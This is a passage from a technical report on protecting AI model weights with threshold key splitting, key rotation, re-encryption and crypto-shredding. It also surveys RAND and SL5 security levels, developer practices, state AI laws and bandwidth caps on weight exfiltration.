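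Herzberg and colleagues guarantee recovery only if there are enough honest holders to meet the threshold on their own. Holders should therefore keep their old shares until everyone has confirmed a new one and a quorum has used the new shares to open a test file.

If a key stays in use for five years, a thief has five years to break into enough locations to steal it, but weekly refreshes cut that to one week. Using the earlier 5% annual chance that each share is compromised, the chance that a thief steals a 3-of-5 group's key over five years is 8% without refreshes, 0.6% with yearly refreshes, and about 1 in 400,000 with weekly ones.

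These figures depend on break-ins being independent and on every intruder losing access before the next refresh. An intruder who stays on a device gets the new share too. Refreshing also does nothing against a fast attack such as the one on Chainflip, where the thief needed less than 20 hours and refreshes were scheduled every three days. Key brokers can refresh their shares automatically every week. People who keep shares on cards in bank vaults can more realistically do so once a year and whenever one of them leaves.

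### Handing the key to new holders

The simplest way to replace a holder is to give their share to a successor, but this lets a thief combine shares obtained before and after the change. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example in which three shares are enough to rebuild a key. A thief controls two members of the old group and two of the new one, too few in either group to rebuild the key, but obtains three different shares in total.

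Resharing avoids this by giving the new group a fresh polynomial. *Pivot* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes a version that can also change the threshold. Suppose the 2-of-3 group above hands its key to a new 3-of-5 group. Old holders 1 and 3 multiply their refreshed shares by their Lagrange coefficients, which gives 3 × 7 ≡ 10 and 6 × 5 ≡ 8. These numbers add up to the key, since 10 + 8 = 18 ≡ 7. Each of the two then shares their number among the five new holders, using a random polynomial of degree two.

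| Old holder and polynomial | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 | New holder 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1: 10 + 2x + x² | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Holder 3: 8 + 4x + 5x² | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum, which is the new share | 8 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 6x + 6x², so any three of them recover the key. New holders 1, 2 and 3 have coefficients 3, −3 and 1, and compute 3 × 8 − 3 × 10 + 2 = −4 ≡ 7. The public key stays the same, so training machines can keep wrapping data keys with it, and the new holders can unwrap every existing wrapped key.

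Old shares still work with each other after resharing. Suppose old holder 2 leaves with a copy of the share 10, and old holder 1 never erased the share 3. Together they can compute 2 × 3 − 10 = −4 ≡ 7 and recover the key. To prevent a former holder from using a kept share to recover the key, at least n − k + 1 of the others must erase theirs. In a 3-of-5 group, that means three of the remaining four. The same condition applies to a refresh.

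Nobody can prove that they have erased a share. If the group doubts that enough old shares are gone, it should create a new key-encryption key and re-wrap the data keys.

The handover is also risky because both groups are active at the same time. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol designed to withstand a thief who controls up to k − 1 members of each group and makes them break the rules. During the handover, the protocol temporarily raises the number of shares needed, for example from three to five. The researchers report that, in large groups, it sends at least 1,000 times less data between members than the best earlier scheme. For five custodians, any of these protocols is efficient enough. Oasis, a blockchain project, has based a key manager design on CHURP, but its design document leaves open whether to add a way to identify who supplied a corrupted share.

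### Re-wrapping the data keys

To re-wrap a data key, an HSM decrypts it with the old key-encryption key and encrypts it again with a new one. The encrypted checkpoint stays as it is. A thousand wrapped keys of about 60 bytes each come to about 60 KB. If a quorum of key brokers takes 0.2 seconds to unwrap each one, the whole job takes just over three minutes.

In January 2026, AWS added an operation to its S3 storage service that changes an existing file's key without moving any data, according to AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026). AWS previously told customers to read and rewrite the whole file. AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* explains that S3 re-encrypts only the data key, which typically takes milliseconds for a file of any size. One bulk job can cover up to 20 billion files, according to AWS's *Update object encryption*.

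The operation can miss copies, which the old key-encryption key can still open. By default it changes only the current version of a file, and the owner must make a separate request for any replica in another storage bucket. It also fails on files that the owner has locked against changes, a common defence against ransomware.

When a cloud service rotates a key, it usually wraps new data keys with new key material but keeps the old material to unwrap existing ones. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* says that rotation does not change existing data keys or re-encrypt any data, and "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". Google Cloud's *Key rotation* says that Google's service also leaves existing data as it is and keeps old key versions active. But according to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*, some of the company's other services automatically re-wrap their old data keys after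 a rotation.

Re-wrapping exposes the data keys to the device that performs it, so an HSM or trusted execution environment should do it, with the quorum's approval. Afterwards, the developer must delete the old wrapped copies and destroy the old key-encryption key. If a thief may have copied the wrapped data keys before the change, the developer should treat the data keys as stolen, because the old key can still unwrap those copies.

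### Re-encrypting the files

Re-encryption takes far more work because a machine must read, decrypt, encrypt and write every byte. At 10 GB per second, a 14 TB checkpoint takes about 23 minutes, and a thousand such checkpoints take about 16 days. Two processor cores can keep up with that rate at the AES speed Asad and Grunseid measured, so storage or the network is likely to be the limit. Ten machines in parallel could re-encrypt all thousand checkpoints in less than two days if the storage system can supply them all.

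The larger drawback may be the security risk. Every checkpoint passes unencrypted through the machine that converts it, so an intruder there could copy the developer's whole archive. The machine therefore needs the same attestation checks as a serving machine, and the quorum should approve the conversion in small batches.

A crash must not leave the only copy half in one key and half in the other. AWS's guidance for encrypted disks avoids this by copying the data to a new disk, checking it, and only then deleting the original. A developer can follow the same order for a checkpoint:

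1. List every copy of the checkpoint, including replicas, earlier versions and backups.
2. Create the new data key, wrap it, and store the wrapped key before converting anything. Otherwise a crash could leave new files that nobody can open.
3. Convert one file at a time and write the result beside the original. Record each finished file in a log, with a hash of its unencrypted contents.
4. After a crash, resume with the first unfinished file. Draw a new random value for it, so that the machine never reuses a nonce with the same key.
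5. Read back the new files, using a data key unwrapped through the normal route, and compare the hashes.
6. Sign a new manifest, then change the single record that tells machines which copy to load.
7. Load the model from the new copy. Once it works, delete the old files and destroy the old data key.

Until the last step, the developer can go back by changing that record again. IANA similarly prepared signatures that would let it reverse its change of the DNSSEC root key. Converting one checkpoint at a time needs only 14 TB of spare space, but reading the new copy back adds another 23 minutes.

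### What no key change can repair

A thief who has both the encrypted files and their data key can decrypt the model. Issuing new shares, changing the key-encryption key or re-encrypting the files doesn't affect the thief's copy. Whether re-encryption is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the thief may have the files, the data key or both.

| What the thief may have | What the developer should do |
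|---|---|
| The data key but not the files | Re-encrypt the files and delete every old copy |
| The files but not the data key | Re-encrypt the files and destroy every copy of the old data key |
| Both | Treat the model as stolen |

If a crash dump exposes a data key but the storage logs contain no unexpected reads of the files, re-encrypting the files under a new key makes the leaked key useless, provided that no old copy survives in a backup. For one valuable checkpoint, this is worth the 23 minutes it takes.

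If a thief has copied the encrypted files but not the data key, re-encrypting the files under a new key lets the developer destroy the old one, so it can't leak later and open the stolen copy. Re-wrapping alone would leave the same data key in use, and every machine that loaded the model would receive it again.

Re-encryption is also the remedy if the original encryption was faulty, for example because a program reused nonces. It protects only against someone who hasn't yet copied the badly encrypted files.

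Without any such reason, re-encrypting on a fixed schedule brings little benefit. It would cut off a thief who had secretly obtained a data key but hadn't yet copied the files. But most places where a thief could find the key are machines that also read the files or hold the unencrypted weights. An annual conversion would also expose every checkpoint to another machine each year.

### Deleting a checkpoint by destroying its key

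Deleting a checkpoint that nobody needs takes less time than re-encrypting it. Suppose a developer suspects that a thief has obtained the data keys of a thousand checkpoints, but needs only ten of those checkpoints. Re-encrypting all thousand would take 16 days. The developer can instead re-encrypt the ten in about four hours and delete the files of the other 990.

If nobody has stolen the data keys, the developer doesn't have to find every copy of the files. It can re-wrap the ten data keys for the checkpoints it is keeping under a new key-encryption key and destroy the old one. The other 990 checkpoints then become unreadable, including copies on forgotten backup tapes. This works only if no unwrapped data key survives elsewhere. If the old key was a threshold ElGamal key, the developer should also delete the data keys wrapped under it, since a future quantum computer could derive the private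 key from the public one.

To destroy a key that exists as shares, the holders must erase enough of them, including any backups, that fewer than k remain.

Cloud services limit how and when a developer can destroy old key material. If AWS generated a key, it keeps the key's old material until the owner deletes the whole key. A developer who wants to destroy old material must therefore create a separate key, use it to re-wrap the data keys it wants to keep, and delete the old key. Google Cloud lets customers destroy individual key versions, but then takes 45 days to remove the material from all its active and backup systems. It also warns that destroying a version still in use can cause permanent data loss. Before destroying a key, the developer should confirm that every checkpoint it intends to keep loads without that key.

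### Changing keys without seeing the data

Proxy re-encryption lets an untrusted server convert an encrypted message from one public key to another without decrypting it. Matt Blaze, Gerrit Bleumer and Martin Strauss published a version based on ElGamal in 1998.

Their version stores hʳ and derives the one-time key from gʳ, the reverse of the scheme described earlier. In an example with P = 23, g = 4 and r = 2, the private key is 7 and the public key h is 8. The stored value is 8² ≡ 18 modulo 23, and the one-time key is derived from 4² = 16. To switch to the private key 3, the owner computes the token, 3/7 ≡ 2 modulo 11, and sends it to the server. The server computes 18² ≡ 2 modulo 23. Whoever has the new private key then computes 1/3 ≡ 4 modulo 11 and uses it to calculate 2⁴ = 16, which gives the one-time key.

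A developer could use this to re-wrap data keys without exposing them to the storage server. Each data key needs one such calculation, and with elliptic curves one processor core can do a thousand in well under a second. But anyone who has the token and the old private key can multiply them (2 × 7 = 14 ≡ 3) to get the new private key. The method therefore suits a planned change better than a response to a stolen key.

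In updatable encryption, the owner sends the storage provider a short token, and the provider uses it to convert the encrypted file itself to a new key. One design uses a function F for which F(a, i) + F(b, i) = F(a + b, i). The provider stores block i of the file, mᵢ, as mᵢ + F(k, i), where k is the key. To change the key to k′, the owner sends the token k′ − k. The provider adds F(k′ − k, i) to the stored block, which becomes mᵢ + F(k′, i). The provider never learns mᵢ or either key.

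In *Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes*, Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues built a lattice-based version of this design and a simpler one from AES, in which every key change adds another layer of encryption. They compared both with an older scheme, ReCrypt, on a single core. The table applies their speeds for 100 KB messages to a 14 TB checkpoint. The growth figures are for 32 KB messages.

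| Scheme | Re-encryption speed | Time for 14 TB on one core | Growth in stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered AES, up to 128 changes | 3,766 MB/s | 62 minutes | 19% |
| Lattice-based | 80 MB/s | 2 days | 36% |
| ReCrypt | 0.14 MB/s | 3.2 years | 3% |

Layered AES looks best for checkpoints. It adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so with 1 MB chunks the growth in file size would fall to about 0.6%. But a machine must remove every layer to load the file. Boneh and colleagues found that files loaded faster with layered AES than with the lattice scheme until they had gone through about 50 key changes. They recommend layered AES for data whose keys will change only 10 or 20 times.

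*Fast and Secure Updatable Encryption* (2020) presents a family of schemes called SHINE. The version for short messages needs one exponentiation per block for each update. That is efficient for small records, but a 14 TB checkpoint has about 440 billion 32-byte blocks. At 20,000 exponentiations a second, one core would need more than eight months to update the checkpoint.

A developer with trusted machines near its storage doesn't need updatable encryption, because ordinary re-encryption at 10 GB per second is faster. Updatable encryption is more useful when an outside company keeps the archive and must not see the weights. To re-encrypt a 14 TB archive itself, the developer would have to download it and upload it again, which takes about three hours each way over a 10-gigabit link. With layered AES, the archive company could convert it in about an hour on one core. But the developer still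 has to trust the company to delete the old version, and a thief who already has that version and its key can still read it.

### How long keys should last

NIST's draft guidance doesn't set a fixed number of years for the keys that protect stored data. Barker and Barker separate the period in which a key may encrypt from the period in which it may decrypt. The table applies their suggestions to the keys in a custody system for weights.

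| Key | Suggested limit on encrypting or signing | Suggested limit on decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | A set amount of data, such as one file | As long as anyone needs the data or it must stay secret |
| Key-encryption key for storage | A set number of data keys | As long as anyone needs the wrapped keys |
| Quorum's private signing key | One to three years | Not applicable |
| Private key that authenticates a machine or approver | One to two years | Not applicable |

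Barker and Barker call their suggested periods for using a key rough guidelines, and base them more on the chance of someone gaining access to the key than on the strength of the cipher. Their table has no entry for key shares. For keys that protect stored data, they limit the amount encrypted under each key so that one leaked key doesn't expose everything. They accept that data kept for many years may need re-encrypting with a new key or a stronger algorithm.

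Using a new data key for each checkpoint fits this advice reasonably well, although one checkpoint can contain thousands of files. The developer also has to choose how many data keys each key-encryption key will wrap. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 54 days uses 1,296 data keys. If one key-encryption key wraps all the data keys for a single run, a leak of that key would expose only that run's checkpoints.

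Google and AWS disagree about changing key-encryption keys on a schedule. Google recommends regular automatic rotation, for example every 90 days. AWS advises against automatic rotation unless a rule requires it. It argues that rotation adds no security because the service keeps the old key material and can still decrypt with it. If a customer turns rotation on, AWS rotates the key every 365 days by default.

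AWS's argument is sound when an attacker takes over an account with permission to decrypt, since the service will use whichever version of the key the data needs. Google's advice makes more sense if only one version leaks, because the thief can unwrap only the data keys wrapped with that version. HSMs are designed to prevent such a leak, so a developer gains more from separate key-encryption keys with separate approval rules than from frequent rotation of a single key. Practising a key change once a year is still worthwhile, as Google notes, because it shows whether the procedure works before an emergency.

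## What do AI developers, standards and laws require of weight keys today?

Published guidance generally calls for AI developers to encrypt their weights, store the keys securely and have more than one person approve sensitive operations. It rarely mentions splitting a key, and the one draft standard that does includes it only as one of two ways to enforce a two-person rule.

### RAND's five security levels

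Much of this guidance builds on five security levels that RAND (2024) defined after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level describes the attackers that a developer at that level could probably withstand. The table lists the rules most relevant to keys and joint control. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Encryption and keys | Approval by several people |
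|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption | Not required |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | At least 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system | Not required |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keys on machines that run nothing less secure | Two people for changes to sensitive code, and several for a full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | A key created and stored only inside a trusted execution environment | More than two people for physical access to the machines |
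| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network or in a purpose-built HSM, and no way to recover a lost key | Several people for any removal of data from the isolated network |

RAND's rules require several people to approve code changes, copies and removals, but don't require anyone to hold a share of a key. RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the second approver of a code change, for example with a command that forces the change through.

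The two highest levels limit how a developer can use joint custody. At SL4 the key exists only inside a trusted execution environment, so no person can hold a share of it. A quorum of people can still approve the code that runs there, as they would a key broker's policy.

At SL5, RAND rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key, which would exclude a separate recovery quorum or an escrow agent. Spare shares in a 5-of-7 group are arguably allowed, because their holders unlock the key by the ordinary route. These shares would be a developer's main protection against permanent loss at this level, which is a strong reason to set k below n.

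RAND describes its levels as a guide for security teams, not a standard they must follow. In 2024, it said that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

A later catalogue, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists six controls for the weights of a deployed model. They include encryption at rest and in transit, hardware-based encryption, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. None of the six requires a second person or a split key.

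### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard gives more detailed requirements for RAND's highest security level. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 as a set of additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

Under the draft, developers should focus dual authorization on operations that involve their most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. At least one person with the highest of five clearance levels must take part in any operation on the weights. Developers can enforce this through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows", so either a cryptographic quorum or a policy quorum would comply. The draft doesn't specify a threshold scheme or values for k and n.

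Requiring a top-level custodian to take part can greatly reduce the risk of a compromised approval. Suppose any two of 100 people can approve an operation, and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having their account taken over. If these risks are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least two people are compromised. If five of the 100 are custodians and one of them must take part, the chance that an attacker can assemble a valid pair falls to 3.1%. The real benefit could be larger because custodians undergo stricter vetting, or smaller because attackers would concentrate on those five people.

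The draft also requires a hardware-protected store for cryptographic keys. Its guidance deals mainly with keys inside AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Each chip must keep its keys in a secure element that the host computer can't reach, and must decrypt incoming data itself. The host's memory would then never contain the data key or unencrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips don't meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory.

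Joint custody would also suit the draft's rules for moving weights between sites. Machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights must be in an isolated "Weight Enclave" within one building. Moving a whole model to another enclave would exceed the limit on outgoing data, so staff must carry it on encrypted physical media. A quorum could withhold the data key until the receiving site confirms that the disk has arrived, so that anyone who stole the disk on the way couldn't decrypt the weights. The draft requires physical safeguards for these transfers but doesn't describe such a procedure.

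The task force behind the standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but that may be too late. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI developers falls short of SL5, and AI will probably automate AI research before those developers reach it.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic has publicly supported two-person access to weights since at least July 2023. In a post that month, it recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that employees ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason.

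Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls access to its own model weights. The ASL-3 protections took effect with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval for that request. The access expires automatically.

The two-person system is an approval workflow and doesn't split a key. Anthropic says it reduces the chance that the takeover of one account will expose the weights. It offers less assurance against dishonest employees, because ASL-3 doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. That includes the people who use the two-person system.

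Other developers have published less detailed rules. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that several people must approve access to storage holding sensitive research weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would let only a small number of experts access a model with critical risks.

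None of these documents describes threshold decryption of weights. That is only weak evidence about what the companies do, because developers have good reason to keep such details private. Anthropic, for example, removes some information from the public version of its safety roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

Anthropic's recent plans put more emphasis on isolating the machines that use the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that it was considering a study of confidential computing throughout model development in February 2026. In April it also listed a project to build a small prototype of a research environment with isolated networks. By May its staff doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and planned to run some models in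 isolated environments soon.

### What the laws ask for

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the Act requires large frontier developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A developer could pursue that aim with or without joint custody of the keys.

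California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, including by insiders. It doesn't prescribe a method of key custody, but developers can be fined if they don't follow their own frameworks. A two-person rule therefore becomes a legal duty once a company writes it into its framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also leaves the choice of security measures largely to developers.

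Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to encrypt unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security and to store the keys on a trusted platform module, a security chip inside a computer. They can instead use other measures that achieve the same aim. The code does not specify how many people it takes to use a key.

Reporting rules also focus on the weights. Under California's law, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a wider definition that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. Neither definition mentions keys, although the theft of several key shares may be the only warning that someone is about to decrypt a model.

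### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A cap on outgoing data can protect weights even after a machine has decrypted them. Models are so large that copying one over a slow enough connection can take years. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take a four-bit version, which for a 2 TB model is about 500 GB. The table shows how long copying 500 GB would take under limits that RAND suggests.

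| Limit | Data allowed out in a year | Time to remove 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 example: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 143 years |
| SL4: 5% of the size of the weights each year | 100 GB | 5 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 10 months |

Without a cap, the same theft would take 67 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The SL5 limit looks surprisingly loose because it is a fixed amount, while the SL4 limit depends on the size of the model. To compensate, SL5 requires several people to review each removal of data, and it keeps the SL4 limit on network connections.

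A thief might not need all 500 GB. RAND notes that a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. For a 2 TB model, that is 200 GB, which a thief could remove in two years under the SL4 limit.

Caps on outgoing data are much harder to apply to a popular public service. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, has to send out 400 GB of text a day. A thief who controlled every serving machine and disguised weights as answers could therefore remove 500 GB in 30 hours. If the service ran on 500 machines, each with its own limit, a thief who controlled only one could send 0.8 GB a day and would need about 21 months.

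RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to be sent. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

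Anthropic had only preliminary limits on outbound data in May 2025. It expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to remove a model before someone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to work out where its data was going, which helped it detect attacks.

Bandwidth caps and key custody cover each other's weaknesses. A cap can't protect a 32-byte data key, which can leave in under a third of a second even at 400 KB an hour. A cap also can't protect a backup disk outside the protected network, but encryption can. A developer that relies on caps should also apply them to the storage that holds the encrypted files. Otherwise a thief could copy those files at full speed and smuggle out only the key.

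### Fewer people and narrower interfaces

A two-person rule is weaker when more people can act as the second person. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 1.7% in a group of 20 and 26% in a group of 100.

RAND allows larger groups for less dangerous kinds of access. Up to 50 people could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on the weights if the code's output was limited. Some experts said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

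Better interfaces can reduce this conflict by letting people use a model without reading its weights. For ordinary use, an interface can accept text and return only the model's answer. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one function that runs data through the model and another that sends back the corrections used in training, so researchers could train the model without opening the weight files.

Such interfaces need careful review. Even if a function returns only one requested weight at a time, a program can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. RAND also warns that an engineer could extract weights through an interface that lets them choose any loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. If a quorum approved either interface, someone could use it to steal the model even if the key were well protected.

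### How much priority should key splitting get?

Key splitting matters most for stored copies. A developer may have one model in service and dozens of archived checkpoints. Bandwidth caps and interface rules give little protection to a backup at an outside storage company or a disk in transit. Encryption is the main barrier there, and splitting the key prevents a single administrator or cloud provider from decrypting the weights alone. Splitting also adds little work, because nobody needs to decrypt the archived checkpoints in a typical week.

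The case for splitting keys is weaker for a model in service, because its weights are unencrypted on many machines and an intruder on one of them doesn't need the key-encryption key to steal them. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for gaps elsewhere, and that one poorly protected copy can undo strong security around the others. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly on the importance of two measures (well-built basic security and confidential computing), and key splitting was not one of them.

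The benefit of splitting a key soon runs out. For example, suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing a model through the one administrator who controls its key, and an independent 5% chance through a serving machine. The total risk of theft is 9.75%.

| Change | Total risk of theft |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.75% |
| Split the key under a 3-of-5 rule | 5.11% |
| Split the key under a 4-of-7 rule | 5.02% |
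| Use 3-of-5 and halve the risk from serving machines | 2.61% |

The first split removes almost half the risk, while moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 removes less than a tenth of a percentage point. After the first split, the developer should focus on the serving machines. For an archived checkpoint that no machine has loaded, the second route doesn't exist, so a higher threshold may be worthwhile.

Much of the first improvement may not require splitting the key, because a well-configured policy quorum in an HSM also stops a lone administrator. Splitting the key mainly adds protection against a flaw in that HSM or a dishonest supplier. Few non-state attackers are likely to exploit such a flaw, so a developer that still has unencrypted copies on ordinary servers should deal with those first.

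Even so, a developer can use HSMs already on sale to set up a quorum for its archived checkpoints before its other security measures are finished. Accelerators that meet the SL5 Standard may take years to design, and isolated networks require new buildings and working habits.
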